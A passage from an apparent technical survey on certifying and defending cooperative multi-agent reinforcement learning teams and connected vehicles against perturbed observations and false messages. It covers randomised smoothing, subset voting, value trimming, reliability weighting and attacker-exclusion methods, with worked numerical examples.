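The best-known certificate for large neural networks comes from randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

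R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The radius R limits the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features.

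Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an agent picks its top action in 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up in 10%. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of that size moves the centre of the noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations, which in the worst case brings both actions to 50%. Any smaller change leaves the top action ahead.

The same radius protects against larger changes to each feature when there are fewer features. In an observation of 96 numbers, like those in the 2020 StarCraft attack, every number could change by up to 0.065 at once. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value could change by only 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half a colour step.

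More noise allows a larger radius but also obscures the input. The system must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 10,000 copies all agree, the radius at 99% confidence is only about 3.3 times σ.

### Certifying a team's actions

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first certificates of this kind for cooperative teams. Treating the joint action as a single answer would be simplest, but it would lower agreement across the noisy copies. If four agents each pick their most common action in 90% of copies, independently of one another, those four actions appear together in only 66%. A single radius would also hide the differences between agents.

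Mu and colleagues therefore calculate a radius for each agent and use the smallest as the team's radius. If three agents have radii of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.12, an adversary can change every agent's observation by up to 0.12 without altering the joint action.

Testing many agents makes errors more likely. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, four agents have up to a 4% chance of at least one error at each step. Over 200 steps, the 800 tests could produce eight false certificates. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of agents would fix this for a single step, but it would also reject many robust agents.

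Mu and colleagues instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those it grants. Each agent gets a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if its favourite action had a probability below 50%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·α/N, where α is the permitted error rate and N is the number of agents. It then certifies the k agents with the smallest p-values. With α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so three agents pass. If every agent had to meet the limit of 0.0125, only one would pass.

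Before this step, Mu and colleagues multiply each p-value by the agent's importance, which is how much its current action adds to the team's estimated reward. An agent that hardly affects the reward passes more easily. This weakens the statistical guarantee, because importance is measured in units of reward. Doubling every reward would double the adjusted p-values and could change which agents pass, even if the agents behaved the same.

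The calculation excludes agents that fail the test, so the team's radius comes from the least robust agent that passed. An agent that failed may change its action under a much smaller attack.

### From actions to total reward

A team's reward can stay the same even when its actions change, as with the crate-pushing robots. If one agent fails the test at one step, the certificate for actions does not show how much reward the team could lose.

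Mu and colleagues find a lower bound on the reward by searching a tree of possible games. Wherever an agent's top action fails the test, the search follows both that action and the runner-up. The lower bound is the lowest total reward at the end of any branch. If two agents' top actions both fail the test at each of ten steps, the tree has about a million branches. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far.

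As written, the algorithm's search can miss the action that is chosen. At an uncertain step, its radius ensures only that the two most frequent actions together keep at least half of the probability. If each kept 30%, a third action could have 40% and be chosen, but the search would not have followed it.

In Switch, a game where four agents must pass through a narrow corridor, a team trained with VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values) had a reward floor of 19.4 at a radius of 0.0147. With more noise, the radius rose to 0.036 and the floor fell to 14. An attack using projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced the reward to 14.4, so the floor was close to what an adversary could achieve. The QMIX team's floor was −20 at every noise level, and its reward under attack was also −20, so a certified team can still perform badly.

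These radii are also very small. The average perturbation in the 2020 StarCraft attack had an L2 norm of at least 0.85, more than 20 times the largest radius that Mu and colleagues certified in these games, although the tasks are different.

Researchers can also certify total reward without following individual actions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes a 2021 method by Aounon Kumar and colleagues that gives the adversary one budget for changing observations over the whole episode. With an L2 budget of 1 and 100 steps, an adversary can change every observation by 0.1 or a single one by 1. If a smoothed agent scores at least 50 points in 90% of episodes under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an adversary with a total budget of 0.5 can lower the z-score of that probability by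 at most 1, from 1.28 to 0.28. The agent therefore still scores at least 50 in at least 61% of episodes. In principle, the method also covers a team, if all members' observations are treated as one long observation and every change counts against one budget.

Li, Panda and Xiang extended such floors to designers who want to avoid bad outcomes, and not only to maximise the average. They value an uncertain return X at

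(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)],

where a negative β means aversion to risk. With β = −0.1, a certain return of 10 is worth 10, but an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth only 5.7. Single agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified floors than ordinary ones, especially against large budgets. Too much caution lowered the floors again.

### Smoothing for path-finding teams

Smoothing can also serve as a training aid. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on a grid of eight by eight cells, where each agent sees only the 25 cells around it. A false wall in one agent's view can make it block a neighbour and jam the whole team. The table shows the share of agents that reached their goals:

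| Training | No attack | Worst of 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, then fine-tuned for smoothness in play | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then a copy trained for smoothness on recorded games | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The fine-tuning rewarded agents for choosing the same action when noise changed their observations. It raised the worst result by 18 points but hardly changed the certified radius. The copy trained on recorded games had the largest radius and the worst results under attack. Ahmed attributes its failure to situations missing from the recordings. A large radius also doesn't require good play, since an agent that always moved left would have an unlimited radius.

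The certificate applies only to agents that add noise and take a vote at every step, which cut their success rate to about 65% even without an attack. Ahmed therefore recommends using the agents without noise, which leaves them uncertified. The tested attacks were also much larger than the certified radius. A change of 0.2 to all 75 numbers in an observation has an L2 norm of 1.73, twelve times the best fine-tuned team's average radius.

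### Voting over subsets of messages

A limit on the size of a change is little use against an insider, which can send any message. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) instead assumed a limit on the number of false messages. They trained each agent to act on its own observation and a random subset of k messages. After training, the agent works out an action for every subset of k messages and takes the one with the most votes, or the median if the action is a number such as a speed.

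Nine messages form 36 subsets of two. If two senders lie, 21 subsets contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one lie. If three lie, the number with only honest messages falls to 15.

For numerical actions, it is enough for a majority of the subsets to be clean. Suppose the clean subsets all give speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour and the others give 200. With two liars, the two middle values of the sorted list both come from clean subsets, so the median is between 40 and 50, but with three liars the median is 200.

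An action within that range can still be unsafe. If half of the subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and half suggest steering right, the median action is to go straight into it. Sun and colleagues expect actions in the range to be relatively safe when the honest suggestions are close together.

For a choice among separate actions, a clean majority is not enough, because the honest votes may be split. If 12 clean subsets favour left, nine favour right and all 15 tainted ones favour stopping, the agent stops. The theorem therefore requires the winning action to have more votes than the number of subsets that could contain a lie:

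votes > C(M, k) − C(M − L, k),

where M is the number of messages, L the number of liars and C(M, k) the number of subsets of k messages. With two liars, the winner needs at least 16 of the 36 votes. At least one clean subset must then have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing who is lying, but it needs an upper limit on the number of liars.

When the condition holds, the agent takes an action it might have taken based on two honest messages. This may not be the best action, or the one it would have chosen without the attack. If the condition holds at every step, the agent's return is at least the worst return its trained policy could get with random subsets of honest messages.

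Smaller subsets tolerate more liars. With nine messages, the largest number of liars that still leaves a majority of clean subsets is:

| Messages per subset | Number of subsets | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 |

An agent that reads fewer messages at a time has less information for each vote, and Sun and colleagues found that smaller subsets lowered the reward when nobody was lying. The loss is worst when only one member knows something important. If one of nine vehicles sees a pedestrian, its warning appears in eight of the 36 pairs of messages, and the agent drives on because the other 28 pairs contain no reason to brake.

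Sun and colleagues tested voting over subsets of two messages in a food-gathering game with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. With this defence, an attacker trained to mislead one agent did little damage when it controlled one or two messages. Agents without the defence sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages at all, and adversarial training did not help, because the attacker could change its messages without limit. Voting still helped against three false messages, although the guarantee no longer applies there. Even acting on a single random pair of messages worked much better than using all of them. If two of nine senders are lying, a random pair contains no false messages 58% of the time.

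### Trimming extreme values

Agents that learn by averaging one another's values can protect themselves by discarding extreme values first. The standard method is weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR), which Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. Let F be the number of hostile agents that an agent expects. Of the values it receives, the agent discards up to F of the highest above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

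Suppose an agent holds 20 and receives 18, 21, 23 and 100. The plain average of all five values is 36.4. Under W-MSR with F = 1, the agent discards 18 and 100 and averages 20, 21 and 23, which gives 21.3. In the earlier example of repeated averaging, a hostile agent that stayed at 1 pulled four honest agents from 0 to 0.89 in ten rounds. With W-MSR, the honest agents would discard its value every round and stay at 0.

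The receiving agent may still keep a less extreme lie. If the hostile agent reports 22 instead of 100, the receiving agent discards the honest 23 and keeps the 22. But this does limited harm, because the honest agents' values always stay within their starting range.

The method needs a well-connected network. If every agent hears from every other, honest agents only have to outnumber hostile ones. In a ring, an agent with a value of 5 whose neighbours report 3 and 8 discards both reports and learns nothing from them.

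Trimming is harder to use for the consensus learners described earlier, which need averaging to combine their private rewards. Suppose a policy gives one agent a reward of 10 and four others nothing, so the true average is 2. The four discard the 10 as a possible lie and stay at 0, and the fifth gradually moves down to join them, so the team ignores the only agent that benefits. Consensus learners also exchange long lists of parameters. Trimming each parameter separately can produce a combination that no agent holds, which may work badly even if every value in it is reasonable.

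### Weighing messages by reliability

An agent can also judge each message against what it already knows. For example, if a teammate reports a target at a place the agent has just searched, the report is probably false. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a filter called ADMAC on this idea in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. The agent scores each action from its own information, then adds the scores from each message, multiplied by that message's weight, which is between 0 and 1. A separate network estimates the weight from the message and what the agent has seen.

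Suppose the agent's own information favours left by 1 point and a false message favours right by 3. Right wins by 2 if the agent gives the message full weight, but left wins by 0.4 if the agent gives it a weight of 0.2. With reduced weights, the agent doesn't have to decide whether a message is true, and a doubtful message can still settle a close choice.

To train the weighing network, Yu, Qiu and colleagues labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would have taken without an attack. The network learns which messages lead to good actions, so it may accept a false message that does no harm. ADMAC performed best overall in three tasks with five agents. Voting over subsets of messages gave some protection but did badly when there was no attack, because agents lost information that only one teammate had.

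Yu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ADMAC, which struggles to judge messages whose content no other agent knows. Those messages are often the most useful. Filters also did poorly against the trained insider in language-model debates.

Using confidence to choose which features to share can even help an adversary. Some vehicle systems save bandwidth by sending only the parts of a feature map where the sender is confident or the receiver needs more information. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, studied an attack that places false features in those areas. With one attacker, the receiver's average precision fell from 91 to 37 out of 100.

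### Excluding vehicles that send false features

A vehicle can test its partners by comparing its own view with the view it gets after adding their data. Testing them one at a time is slow, so *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) splits them into two halves and tests each half together. The vehicle accepts a half if the result agrees with its own view, and otherwise splits it again. If one of 64 partners is hostile, this takes 12 tests instead of 64. With many hostile partners, it can take more tests than checking each one separately.

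In a task that labels every point on a map of the surroundings, the score (out of 100) was 40.5 when all vehicles were honest and 37.1 when the receiving vehicle used only its own sensors. A PGD attack lowered the score to 14.3, and the defence raised it to 39.3. Against another standard attack, the defended score was 38.0, which preserved about a quarter of the 3.4-point gain from cooperation.

The comparison has to allow for honest differences, since vehicles share data to see what they would otherwise miss. Hu and colleagues score detected objects by checking whether those the receiver saw are still there after fusion, so extra objects count little or not at all. An honest partner can then report a hidden pedestrian, but an adversary could also invent one in a blind spot.

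Several hostile senders can also make one another look trustworthy. Suppose each vehicle sends one number, and the receiver distrusts vehicles whose numbers are far from the others on average. If three honest vehicles send 0 and three hostile ones send 1, every vehicle has the same average distance, 0.6. If there are two honest vehicles and four hostile ones, the average distance is 0.8 for the honest vehicles and 0.4 for the hostile ones, so the receiver trusts the hostile ones.

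The same thing happened to LUCIA, a 2025 defence that weights senders by the distance between their features. GLST, the defence that He and colleagues propose, combines that distance with two other checks. One looks for local differences in areas where the receiver is unsure, and the other compares each sender's overall pattern with the receiver's own. The table shows average precision:

| Attackers | No defence | LUCIA | GLST |
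|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 25 | 79 |
| 3 | 17 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | 67 |

The attackers worked out their false features without coordinating, but they all attacked the same network with the same goal, which was apparently enough to make their features alike. None of them tried to get past GLST in particular, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

GLST and CP-uniGuard both rely on the receiver's own sensors. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and allows up to four of five vehicles to be hostile, possibly including the receiver. Its method, PRBI, uses the previous frame as its reference. About 80% of detected objects normally match from one frame to the next, but under attack the figure rarely exceeds 30%.

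In each frame, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups and checks whether each group's combined view matches the last trusted frame. A hostile vehicle makes its group fail. In a random split, each attacker has about an even chance of being in a given group, so a group avoids all k attackers with probability of roughly 1/2ᵏ. PRBI reverses this to estimate their number:

k ≈ log₂(1 / share of checks passed).

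If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers. The main suspects are the vehicles that have never been in a group that passed.

With five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker within about two to four frames on average and needed about 2.5 checks per frame. When two of the five were hostile, it recovered 79% to 87% of the precision lost to three attacks, and wrongly excluded an honest vehicle in 6% of cases. It took much longer with larger groups, up to 500 frames for 20 vehicles, which is 50 seconds at ten frames per second.

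PRBI can cope with a hostile majority because it doesn't count votes. But its first frame must be correct, and the set of attackers must not change. It also assumes that an attack causes a sudden difference between frames. The attack that shifts a nearby car by half a metre per frame would probably go undetected, since each false position is close to the last.

### Agreement and independent errors

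Smoothing and voting over subsets both began as defences for single classifiers. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi classified images from random subsets of pixels, so that an adversary who changed a few pixels could affect only some of the votes. Sun and colleagues later applied this approach to messages instead of pixels. Trimming comes from distributed computing, which has studied unreliable members since well before deep learning.

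Distributed computing also studies how to get all honest members to make the same decision, a problem these certificates do not solve. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described it as a story about Byzantine generals who must agree to attack or retreat, although some are traitors who send different messages to different people. They proved that, without signed messages, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors, so at least four generals are needed to tolerate one traitor.

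A team whose members each have a certificate can still fail to coordinate. Suppose some honest messages favour pushing the crate left and others favour pushing it right. One robot's vote may come out left and the other's right, perhaps because an insider sent them different messages. Each robot has taken an action that honest messages support, so both certificates hold, but the crate doesn't move. An agreement protocol would make both robots use the same set of messages, but it takes extra rounds of communication, which fast-moving vehicles may not have time for.

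Counting liars also assumes that an adversary must corrupt members one at a time. If three members each make an error 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10%. Vehicles that run the same network may all misread the same altered sign. None of them is lying, so a guarantee against two liars does not cover this case. If a vehicle with a different network read the sign correctly, a filter based on agreement would exclude it as an outlier.
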